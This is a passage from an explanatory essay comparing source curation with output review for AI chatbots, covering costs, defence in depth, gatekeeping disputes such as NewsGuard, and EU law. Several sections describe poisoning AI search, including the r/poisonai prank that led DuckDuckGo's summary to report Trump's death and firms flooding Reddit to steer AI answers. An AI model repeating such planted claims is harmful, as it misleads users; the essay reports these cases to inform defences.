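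Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first point is fair, since the test used questions chosen to be difficult. NewsGuard had also investigated every story beforehand, so the test may provide little evidence about falsehoods that nobody has checked.

NPR also found that AI answers and search results linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at broadly similar rates. The chatbots' advantage therefore seems to have come from how they handled their sources, not from finding better ones. One ChatGPT answer, for example, included a note that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. These findings are some of the best evidence that a strong model can partly make up for an uncurated web.

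The sources still seemed to matter for at least one chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. State-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to rebut the story than in those where it succeeded. The bad sources may have misled the model, or the hardest stories may have had few good sources. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack's research also suggests that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

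Language can create a similar imbalance. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers link this to the government's control of Chinese-language media, and they found the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom. All the other audits described here that report their language used English, so they may overstate how well chatbots serve people who ask in those countries' languages.

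### An invented death on Reddit

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary that falsely claimed President Trump had died of rabies on June 7. The claim came from a joke on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd falsehoods hoping that AI systems will repeat them. The forum had started only in January and had about 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, which credits the technology site Futurism with breaking the story.

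The forum's users wrote that Vice President Vance, supposedly also dead, had bitten the president because he believed rabies would confer superpowers. A fake news site called WKNA49 then ran the story, which gave the joke false corroboration. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) reports that the site itself appeared to rely heavily on AI. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the summary cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and did not mention Trump.

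DuckDuckGo said that its summary feature had been "deliberately tricked". The company corrected the answer and promised further updates. The documented case involves only DuckDuckGo, so it doesn't show that the pranksters could fool other AI search tools.

The trick resembles the spammer's nine throwaway pages. PageRank can count one person's links as independent votes, just as an AI summary can treat copies of one story as independent reports. According to DuckDuckGo, its summaries were especially exposed because they cite only one or two sources. An allowlist of established news outlets would have excluded both Reddit and WKNA49. A groundedness check would have rejected the ABC citation but might have accepted the fake article. The simplest output check would have been to ask whether any major news organisation had reported the president's death.

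Few readers probably believed that story, but a false claim about an obscure product is much harder to notice. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that companies selling peptides, which some people take as supplements, had been flooding a forum for "biohackers" with posts meant to influence AI answers. Such posts could lead an AI system to recommend a compound that does not exist, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' simulated attack.

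Reddit is an attractive target because it is among the sites that chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). In AdNews's *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), Reddit says its improved detection software blocks 23 million views of spam a day and has caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. But Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai because it considers the forum obvious satire, which its rules allow. An AI company that relied on Reddit's moderators to keep out falsehoods would still let in satire, so it needs its own rule about which forums its system may read.

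## What each approach costs and what using both adds

The work of curation, such as writing rules about sources, depends mainly on the number of documents, while the work of review depends mainly on the number of answers to check. Which approach takes less work therefore depends largely on how many questions people ask.

### The break-even point

Suppose an organisation vets *D* documents at a price of *p* each and spends *U* on upkeep. Alternatively, it leaves the sources unvetted and pays people to review a share *s* of its *N* answers, at a price of *r* each. Then

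cost of curation = *D* × *p* + *U*

cost of review = *N* × *s* × *r*

and the two are equal when

*N* = (*D* × *p* + *U*) / (*s* × *r*)

The archive in the Icelandic study had about 670 relevant articles, and Einarsson and colleagues paid their reviewers about 10.45 euros per answer. If we assume that vetting an article costs 50 euros, vetting them all once would cost 33,500 euros, as much as reviewing about 3,200 answers. Reviewing every answer is cheaper when there are fewer than that.

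| Change to the example | Cost of curation (euros) | Answers at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,500 | 3,200 |
| Reviewers read one answer in ten | 33,500 | 32,000 |
| Reviewers read one answer in a hundred | 33,500 | 321,000 |
| Staff recheck a fifth of the articles each year for five years | 67,000 | 6,400 |
| Vetting costs 10 euros per article | 6,700 | 640 |
| Vetting costs 219 euros per article | 146,700 | 14,000 |

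The last two rows use published prices from biology and treat a dollar as a euro. *Crowdsourcing and curation* puts the labour at $2.75 to $10 per paper, for curators who take 5.5 to 20 minutes per abstract. *How much does curation cost?* (Karp, 2016) gives $219 per article for EcoCyc, a database whose curators write short reviews and fill in hundreds of data fields. Approving or rejecting an existing leaflet is a much smaller job than that, so 50 euros seems a reasonable guess.

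The share of answers reviewed matters most, but reviewing a smaller share also gives less protection. An organisation that reviews only some answers can choose them better if the system states how confident it is in each one. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six kinds of financial paperwork through four models, aiming to leave no more than 1% of items wrong. With a plain tool, people had to check everything. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, they had to check only 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 tests. At the Icelandic prices, reviewing 49% of answers would move the break-even point to about 6,500. But in summaries of real fund documents, the stated confidence barely distinguished right from wrong, so the saving may not carry over to free-text answers.

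Upkeep can prevent curation from paying for itself. Rechecking a fifth of the articles each year would cost 6,700 euros, as much as 640 reviews. A service that answers fewer than 640 questions a year would never recover the original 33,500 euros.

Poor coverage can have the same effect. The Icelandic archive left about 43 more questions per hundred unanswered than web search did. Reviewing a hundred web answers would cost 1,045 euros. If staff had to answer the extra 43 questions themselves, at more than about 24 euros each, the curated service would cost more than reviewing the web answers, even if the vetting were free.

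### What review costs in practice

The Icelandic reviewers were students, but professionals can check short texts for a similar price. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 5.1 minutes to review an AI-written text for patients and 18.5 minutes to write one themselves. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note in simulations. At an assumed 100 euros an hour, five minutes of a professional's time would cost about 8 euros.

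These times can understate the total work, because a hurried review leaves some of it for somebody else. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician who received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the patient's medicines without explaining why doctors had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers. The hospital that sent it may have saved time, but anyone who needed the reasons had to look for them in the original records.

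People can review every answer if a professional already handles the chatbot's answers before they reach the public. Caddy is an AI assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps people with problems such as debt and housing. It uses only pre-approved sources, and a supervisor must review every response, according to Stanford Law School. The UK government's *Caddy* page reports that 80% of responses needed no revision, and that writing, checking and returning a response took about four minutes. *Frontline services* reports that Caddy halved the time taken to respond to questions in a randomised trial.

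A four-minute wait is tolerable for an adviser who would otherwise search for the answer, but probably not for someone using a public chatbot. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. Showing the beginning of an answer before the rest was ready also tested well, but the team would have to redesign some of its safety checks to allow it.

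Users asked about 26,000 questions in the two pilots of GOV.UK Chat. Reviewing all the answers at the Icelandic price would have cost about 270,000 euros. In the larger pilot, the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, less than 5% of the questions asked.

Vetting the sources page by page would have been expensive too. At 50 euros a page, vetting the roughly 100,000 pages the chatbot draws on would cost 5 million euros, the price of about 480,000 reviews. The team avoids most of this cost because government departments already write and maintain the pages. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* describes how software narrows a collection of more than 700,000 pages to these 100,000, mainly by removing types of document likely to contain personal data. The publishing system sends each new or updated page to the search index.

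Someone still has to keep the pages current. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says the team reviewed every type of document on the site and adjusted the search to favour more current ones. But Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) acknowledges that the chatbot can be only as good as what departments publish. An organisation without such a publisher would have to pay for keeping the pages current itself.

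### When review stops being worthwhile

If errors are rare and cheap to put right, checking for them costs more than it saves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, estimates the error rate below which this happens as

*q* = κ / (*c* − *R*)

Here κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, *R* is the time needed to fix it, and *c* is the time lost if it gets through. If these are 5, 10 and 600 minutes, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If *c* is 60,000 minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.008%. A hospital should therefore keep checking drug advice at error rates too low to justify checking marketing slogans.

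The organisation also has to know its error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

### Automated curation and automated checks

Software makes both approaches much cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), using language models to write and rank a pair of sample answers cost one to two cents. If judging a document or a chatbot's answer also cost two cents, checking the 670 Icelandic articles would cost about $13, and checking 3,200 answers would cost about $64. At those prices, the quality of the software's judgments matters far more than the number of items it checks.

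A training corpus is too large for people to vet at any plausible price. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write the training data for 64 language models. That cost was at least ten times the cost of the training run for every model, and 300 times for GPT-4. Vetting is cheaper than writing, but even at a hundredth of the price, vetting GPT-4's data would have cost three times as much as training the model.

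AI agents can now do some of this work. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, had agents repeatedly choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that handles images and text. Within ten rounds, the best agents matched strong published selection methods. However, their goal was to raise the model's test scores, not to keep out false material. Kang and colleagues recommend that people or software review the chosen data, partly because an agent may remove underrepresented examples.

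Filtering a training corpus takes computation once, while an output classifier takes computation for every answer. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed for training, and the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips. Anthropic's latest classifiers add about 1% to the computation for each answer. If both figures applied to the same model, the classifier would overtake the filter in total computation once the model had used 83% as much computation on answering as on training. For Anthropic's original design, which added 23.7%, that point would come at 3.5%.

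This comparison leaves out the work of correcting mistakes. If a filter removed the wrong material, the developer may have to train the model again, whereas Anthropic has corrected its classifiers within weeks. Curation can also require ongoing work. Einarsson and colleagues suggest having a model vet each web page as the chatbot cites it, which would add a second pass to every question.

With AI agents, acting on a review can cost more than the review itself. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents attempted computer tasks while automated reviewers criticised their work. Adding a second reviewer raised the success rate from 62.7% to 64.4% and the average cost per attempt from $0.47 to $0.60, so each extra success cost nearly $8. With four reviewers, the reviews cost about $0.14 per attempt, while the agent's own work, including corrections, cost $0.48.

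### The case for using both

Many safety engineers would combine input curation with output oversight because they favour *defence in depth*, which means using several protections so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. But if the safeguards always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is no safer than using one.

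The same reasoning applies to curation and review. Suppose that without curation, 1,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers (1%) would be bad. Curation prevents 700 of these by removing faulty sources, but it can't prevent the other 300, which are misreadings and omissions. The table shows how many bad answers get through with each of three output checks.

| Controls | Catches 92% of all errors | Catches 92% of source errors, 40% of the rest | Catches 10% of source errors, 92% of the rest |
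|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Curation alone | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Output check alone | 80 | 236 | 654 |
| Both | 24 | 180 | 24 |

If the check is equally good at finding both kinds of error, adding curation cuts the remaining bad answers from 80 to 24, or 0.024% of all answers. If the check is worse at finding the errors that curation leaves behind, 180 remain (0.18%), and curation has removed only 56 that the check would have missed. In that case, most of the curation money is spent preventing errors that the reviewers would have caught anyway.

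The last column resembles a groundedness check, which passes an answer that accurately repeats an outdated leaflet. Curation makes a very large difference here because it removes the errors that the check can't detect. An organisation should therefore choose the check that best finds the errors its curators miss, even if another check catches more errors overall.

Research on clinical notes suggests that the danger in the middle column is real. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of 88%. Yet the physicians in Biro's study caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors. The tasks differed in other ways, but misheard words are probably easier to notice than a plausible false statement or a missing fact. A reviewer's success with ordinary errors may not reliably predict how many of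 the surviving errors they will catch.

Two checks can also miss the same errors if they rely on the same model or reference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of models which found that their errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Ahuja found a wrong answer in one of the study's answer keys. Two models had lost marks for answering correctly, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check had passed, and Ahuja noticed the error only because the result looked implausible.

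### How curation changes the work of review

Cleaner sources make errors rarer, which lowers the precision of an output check. In the earlier example of a check with 92% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, 16% of the flags were right. After curation cuts the share of bad answers from 1% to 0.3%, the check catches 276 of the 300 bad answers and raises about 4,985 false alarms, so only 5% of its flags are right.

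Sorting the flags at 10.45 euros each would cost about 55,000 euros, down from about 61,000, but the cost per error caught would triple from about 67 euros to 199. Whether that is too much depends on the harm a bad answer can do. It is a low price for catching a dangerous drug combination, but if the error is a wrong library opening time, the organisation would do better to turn the check off.

Reviewers may also check less carefully if they know that people have vetted the sources. This is sensible under Lijo's assumptions. As drafts improve, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks less, so the share of drafts with an error left after checking stays the same until the error rate falls below the threshold. With the figures above, cutting errors from 5% to 1% would save about eight minutes of checking per draft without making the final work any more accurate. The exact result depends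 on how quickly reviewers find errors, but reviewers could plausibly be tempted to use better drafts to work faster.

Reviewers who overestimate how good the drafts are can check too little and miss errors. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked company reports that each contained nine figures. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of reports, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment tested one AI model rather than people, but AVA's users also seemed to trust answers more because they came from the World Bank. An organisation should tell its reviewers how often the answers are wrong, not just that the sources are good.

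A service that uses both controls can still give many imperfect answers. GOV.UK Chat draws only on official pages, and a language model checks each response in a second pass before the user sees it. The team rated 90% of answers accurate, and most of the rest seem to have been incomplete rather than false. The chatbot also gave no answer to about 12% of the questions within its scope. The team hasn't published results with either control switched off, so these figures don't show how much each control contributed.

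### Where to put the effort

A *closed-topic service*, such as a hospital's medicines chatbot, should spend first on its documents, because the same few hundred leaflets will support most of its answers. The librarian can use the questions it can't answer to decide what to add. Software can check every answer for groundedness and dangerous drug pairs, while a pharmacist reads a sample. If the service gets only a few dozen questions a week, the pharmacist can read every answer.

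People can't vet the pages an *open-web assistant* uses, so more of the money has to go on checking answers. Broad rules about sources still cost little. For example, the assistant could ignore forums for questions about medicines but use them for complaints about internet providers. Its output checks should compare important claims with an independent reference, because a planted page will support its own false claim. When reviewers find a bad answer, they should also report the page behind it, so that one correction protects later users.

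For a downloadable model, the developer should concentrate on the training data and on testing before release, because users can remove an output filter. Combining circuit breaking with data filtering helps, though it doesn't stop every attack. A company that later builds a chatbot on the model still needs to vet its own documents and check the chatbot's answers.

An agent that acts on what it reads needs controls on both its inputs and its outputs, because it may send a payment before anyone has read its report. The operator should restrict its sources in the software's settings and require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse. People can't approve everything, because their capacity for review doesn't grow when agents produce more work, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. A full record of the agent's steps may not help them much. In *Overseeing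 Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reading such records missed small errors with serious effects. Someone approving a payment would probably do better with the invoice, the supplier's details from an independent register, and enough time to compare them.

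## Who decides which sources count

Whoever chose the sources for a chatbot with a billion users would have a great deal of power over what people read, far more than a librarian who chooses a hospital's leaflets. People who disagreed with the choices would want to know who made them and how to object.

### The gatekeeping objection

Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list "concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains the list". One worry is that readers cannot see what the list excludes, because a chatbot's citations show which sources it used but not whether a relevant study or newspaper is missing.

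A curator may exclude minority views without intending to. They can have a good reason for rejecting each partisan page and still end up with a library that covers only one side of an argument. Einarsson and colleagues point out that checking sources one at a time won't reveal this, because every source may pass while the answer as a whole is one-sided.

New findings are at a disadvantage too, because official bodies can be slow to accept them. In March 2020, the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne", and it did not clearly accept airborne spread until 2021. A chatbot limited to the organisation's website could have repeated the error while scientists elsewhere were publishing evidence against it.

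Lists of trusted sources can also put small languages at a disadvantage. The Icelandic study's list includes 11 news sites. Two are Icelandic outlets, both of which publish in English, and RÚV, the public broadcaster, is absent. The omission probably did little harm, because the model mostly ignored the list. If the team had enforced the list in the search tool, the chatbot could not have cited RÚV.

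The worst case is that an outside interest gains control of the list of approved sources, because a corrupt decision affects as many answers as a good one. If a drug company persuaded the hospital's librarian to approve a misleading leaflet, every answer about that drug could repeat its claims. A groundedness check, which compares answers with their sources, would not catch the error.

### Replies to the objection

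Defenders of curation reply that something always selects the sources, even when nobody keeps a list. In Iceland, the web version's answers cited news outlets covered by a national media survey 153 times, and 57% of these citations went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. When Einarsson and colleagues reran the questions with a slightly different set-up, the lean disappeared. The politics of an outlet's audience are only a rough guide to the politics of an article, but no editor had chosen either mix of sources, and a reader who objected would have had nobody to complain to.

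A published list is easier to contest. The team printed the full list, so outsiders can see that RÚV is missing and that the "reputable news outlets" include the website of European Movement Ireland, a pro-EU group. Yet one reviewer objected to a cited article because "the European Movement" had published it. Search companies do not publish their rankings in a form that allows this kind of criticism.

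Output rules also impose views. When Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, it decided what people could learn. A reviewer who rejects an answer as unbalanced needs an opinion about what balance is. Users can see a refusal, but if a checker rewrites an answer without telling them, they know no more about what is missing than if a source had been excluded.

These replies show that curation is not the only form of gatekeeping, but curation can still do harm. The objection is strongest when the list is secret, shared by many services, and not open to appeal.

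### Wikipedia's public list

Volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia keep a public list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have debated repeatedly. Its ratings run from "generally reliable" to "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors may still cite a deprecated source in narrow circumstances, for example as evidence of the publisher's own position, but software warns anyone who tries to add one.

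Each entry summarises the arguments and links to the discussions behind it. To challenge a rating, an editor starts a new discussion on a public noticeboard. For a major dispute, editors can hold a formal "request for comment", which often runs for about a month. Someone who took no part in the debate usually judges which side had the better arguments under Wikipedia's policies, rather than just counting votes.

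Wikipedia's ratings of sources can be specific. Fox News has had separate entries for its general reporting, its coverage of politics and science, and its talk shows, and only the first was rated "generally reliable". Specific ratings can still cause disputes. In 2024, editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The League objected, and more than 40 Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to step in. The Foundation replied that volunteers, not its staff, make such decisions.

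Outsiders could read the whole debate, which is far more than a search engine offers, but the League could appeal only to the community that had made the decision. People with the time and patience to argue on a noticeboard also have more influence over the list.

An AI company could not safely turn this list into an allowlist. On Wikipedia, a source's absence from the list means only that editors haven't debated it enough, so they judge it in the ordinary way. An allowlist would exclude every unlisted source, including most local newspapers, most specialist journals and most sources in other languages.

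### The conflict over NewsGuard

NewsGuard, the company behind the chatbot audits, scores news sites out of 100. Its journalists consider whether a site publishes false material, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). NewsGuard's customers include AI companies and firms that advise advertisers, so a site with a low score could lose income and its place in AI answers.

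Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, accuses NewsGuard of targeting conservative media. NewsGuard gave the Newsmax website a score of 20. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, contends in published studies that liberal outlets tend to get higher scores. NewsGuard responds that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and that the conservative Daily Caller scores higher than the liberal Daily Kos.

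This evidence doesn't settle whether the ratings are biased. A gap in average scores could mean the raters are unfair or the outlets differ in reliability, and a few favourable pairs cannot rule out an overall bias. A better test would have people with different politics apply the criteria to articles with the publishers' names removed.

In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over documents going back to 2018. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to keep advertising away from certain publishers. FTC chairman Ferguson defended the demand in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that the agency had not singled out NewsGuard, since seventeen such demands were outstanding.

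NewsGuard said the demand was retaliation for its journalism, pointing to a 2024 post in which Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, accused it of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. By January 2026 it had handed over more than 41,000 pages, and it said its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising service under investigation. It sued in February 2026, claiming violations of its constitutional rights.

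The FTC also restricted NewsGuard's potential customers. In 2025 it let two large advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG, merge on the condition that they make no agreements to steer advertising according to political or ideological viewpoints. After comments from Newsmax and others, the FTC defined such viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

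Three more agencies accepted similar terms in April 2026. The FTC argues that the agencies imposed a common standard on the whole industry when they should have competed to offer advertisers different ones. Havas later settled too, and the FTC says similar orders now cover all six of the largest agencies. Under the April settlement, an agency may still use such criteria if an advertiser explicitly asks, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

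The FTC withdrew its demand for documents that month, telling the court that the settlement had made them unnecessary. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* treats the withdrawal as a victory for NewsGuard. NewsGuard told the court that the settlement had made the harm worse by discouraging agencies from buying the ratings. The judge refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and federal appeals judges questioned its lawyer about that harm at a hearing on 6 October 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

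The FTC has a reasonable point about shared lists. If every large agency uses the same list, a site with an unfair score can't turn to another large agency, and it would have the same problem if every large AI company used the list. But the orders also forbid agencies from applying certain criteria for judging news, including journalistic standards, by default, so the government now has a say in which standards count. The orders bind advertising agencies, so AI companies can still license the scores.

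The case also shows a risk of publishing one's judgments. Wikipedia's critics can argue on a noticeboard, but a publisher with political allies may prefer to go to a regulator. NewsGuard was only partly open to begin with. Its criteria are public, but a subscription costs $4.95 a month, and Ferguson questioned whether ratings licensed to paying customers counted as journalism for the public.

### State control where nobody curated

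Governments can influence a model's sources even when no one draws up a list of them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in six studies, published in *Nature* as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. A government that controls a country's media influences much of the text available in that country's language, and AI developers collect that text in bulk.

*Language models trained on state media sources launder propaganda*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a study of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of one language's speakers. Where the state had more control over the media, models described the government and institutions more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the countries differ in other ways too.

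The team therefore looked more closely at China and found material scripted or curated by the Chinese state in datasets used to train language models. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports that after the researchers gave an open-weight model extra training on such material, its answers about China's leaders and political institutions became more positive. Two further studies compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English and found the difference that NPR described.

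The extra training is the best evidence that state media can influence a model's output, because the researchers controlled the text used in it. They could not run the same test on commercial models, whose training data is mostly secret. One of the comparisons used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the effect may be larger or smaller now. The researchers concede in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that no single study could prove the claim, though they find the combination compelling.

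Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told Rediff in *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) that the results are "not evidence that AI companies set out to curry favour" with governments. The study is therefore a strong reply to the gatekeeping objection, because government newspapers could influence the answers without anyone at these companies approving a list of them.

Careless curation could make this worse. An allowlist of a country's largest news outlets would look sensible in Iceland, but where the state runs those outlets, it would remove the independent sources and keep the official ones. Deleting state media might leave too little text for a model to learn the language well. Adding exile newspapers and translated reporting would probably work better, although someone would still have to decide which were independent.

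### Ways to limit a curator's power

The main proposals deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the list and its criteria | Outsiders can find omissions and mistakes | Publishers can pressure whoever keeps the list |
| Allow appeals | Curators can correct unfair exclusions | Small publishers may not have the time or know they are missing |
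| Use independent labels | A service doesn't judge its own sources | The power moves to the labeller |
| Let users choose domains | Users can disagree with the curator | Many will keep the default or choose sources they already agree with |
| Judge each page for each question | One bad article needn't exclude a whole site | Thousands of small decisions are hard to inspect |

Publishing the list is the easiest remedy, and appeals depend on it, because a newspaper can't contest an exclusion it doesn't know about. A useful list would give a reason and a date for each decision, including rejections. The curator could then review old decisions on a schedule, which would help in taking new findings into account.

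Einarsson and colleagues suggest that experts outside the institution could label sources, so that a public body does not have to judge them itself. The NewsGuard case suggests using several labellers, because one dominant labeller would also be a gatekeeper. Einarsson and colleagues also propose letting users limit a question to particular domains, which few mainstream chatbots allow. They have not yet tested how either remedy affects what users trust or check.

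Judging individual pages avoids some of the unfairness of labelling publishers. Reviewers in the Icelandic study flagged citations to the news site Vísir eight times. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public. A single label for the whole site would have been wrong for either the opinion pieces or the newsroom's reporting.

Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, go further and judge a page only in relation to a particular question. A drug manufacturer's page may be a fine source for which tablet strengths exist, but a poor one for whether its drug is better than a rival's. They score each pairing of question and page as

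*S* = (*I* × *A* × *O* × *P*)^(1/4)

Here *I* is the publisher's stake in the question, *A* is how strongly the page argues for one side, *O* is how poorly it discloses the stake, and *P* is how independent it appears. Each runs from 0 to 1. If the manufacturer's comparison page scored 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75, *S* would be about 0.73. A system could then pass the page, pass it with a note about the publisher's interest, exclude it or send it to a person.

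Under the formula, if a page fully discloses its interest, *O* is zero and so is *S*, however biased the page is. That makes sense for a human reader, who sees the disclosure. But a chatbot may leave the disclosure out of its answer, which is the problem Zhou and Qian want to solve. A system should therefore keep the note even when the score is low.

In a pilot with 200 real pages, 55% of the scored pages about products scored 0.5 or higher, compared with 20% of those about subjects such as health and finance. Excluding all pages with these scores would have discarded 38% of the evidence, when higher-ranked pages are given more weight. Only one person scored each page, and Zhou and Qian did not test whether the method improves answers. For now, the method is a promising way to select doubtful pages for a reviewer, but it does not replace a published list.

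### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for both curation and output oversight, but the main ones for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but lawmakers postponed both dates.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content (Article 53) | Developers of general-purpose models | Applies to models released since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
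| Data governance (Article 10) | Developers of high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Developers of high-risk systems, who must design for it | Same dates as Article 10 |
| Relevant input data and trained overseers (Article 26) | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Same dates as Article 10 |

The December 2027 date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as marking exams, selecting job applicants and helping judges research the law. The August 2028 date covers AI in products that certain other EU safety laws regulate. A chatbot that answers questions about library opening hours falls in neither group.

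Article 10 is the Act's main rule on curation. Developers must record where their data came from, look for gaps and harmful biases, and take account of where people will use the system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A developer who trained a high-risk system for Iceland on mostly American material might therefore have to justify that choice. But Article 10 covers data for training, validation and testing, so it does not directly govern the leaflets that a chatbot retrieves. Article 26's duty on input data comes closer to covering those leaflets.

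Article 14 covers oversight of outputs. Developers must let people override the system and help them understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to approve every answer.

Of these rules, only the training summary requirement already lets the public see the sources. Developers must use the European Commission's template and list the top 10% of the web domains they collected content from, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

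The summary would help someone find out whether a model had been trained heavily on a particular state broadcaster. It is much less useful for finding exclusions. A small Icelandic newspaper could be missing because the developer left it out of the training data or because it was too small to list. None of the four articles requires a chatbot's operator to publish its allowlist.
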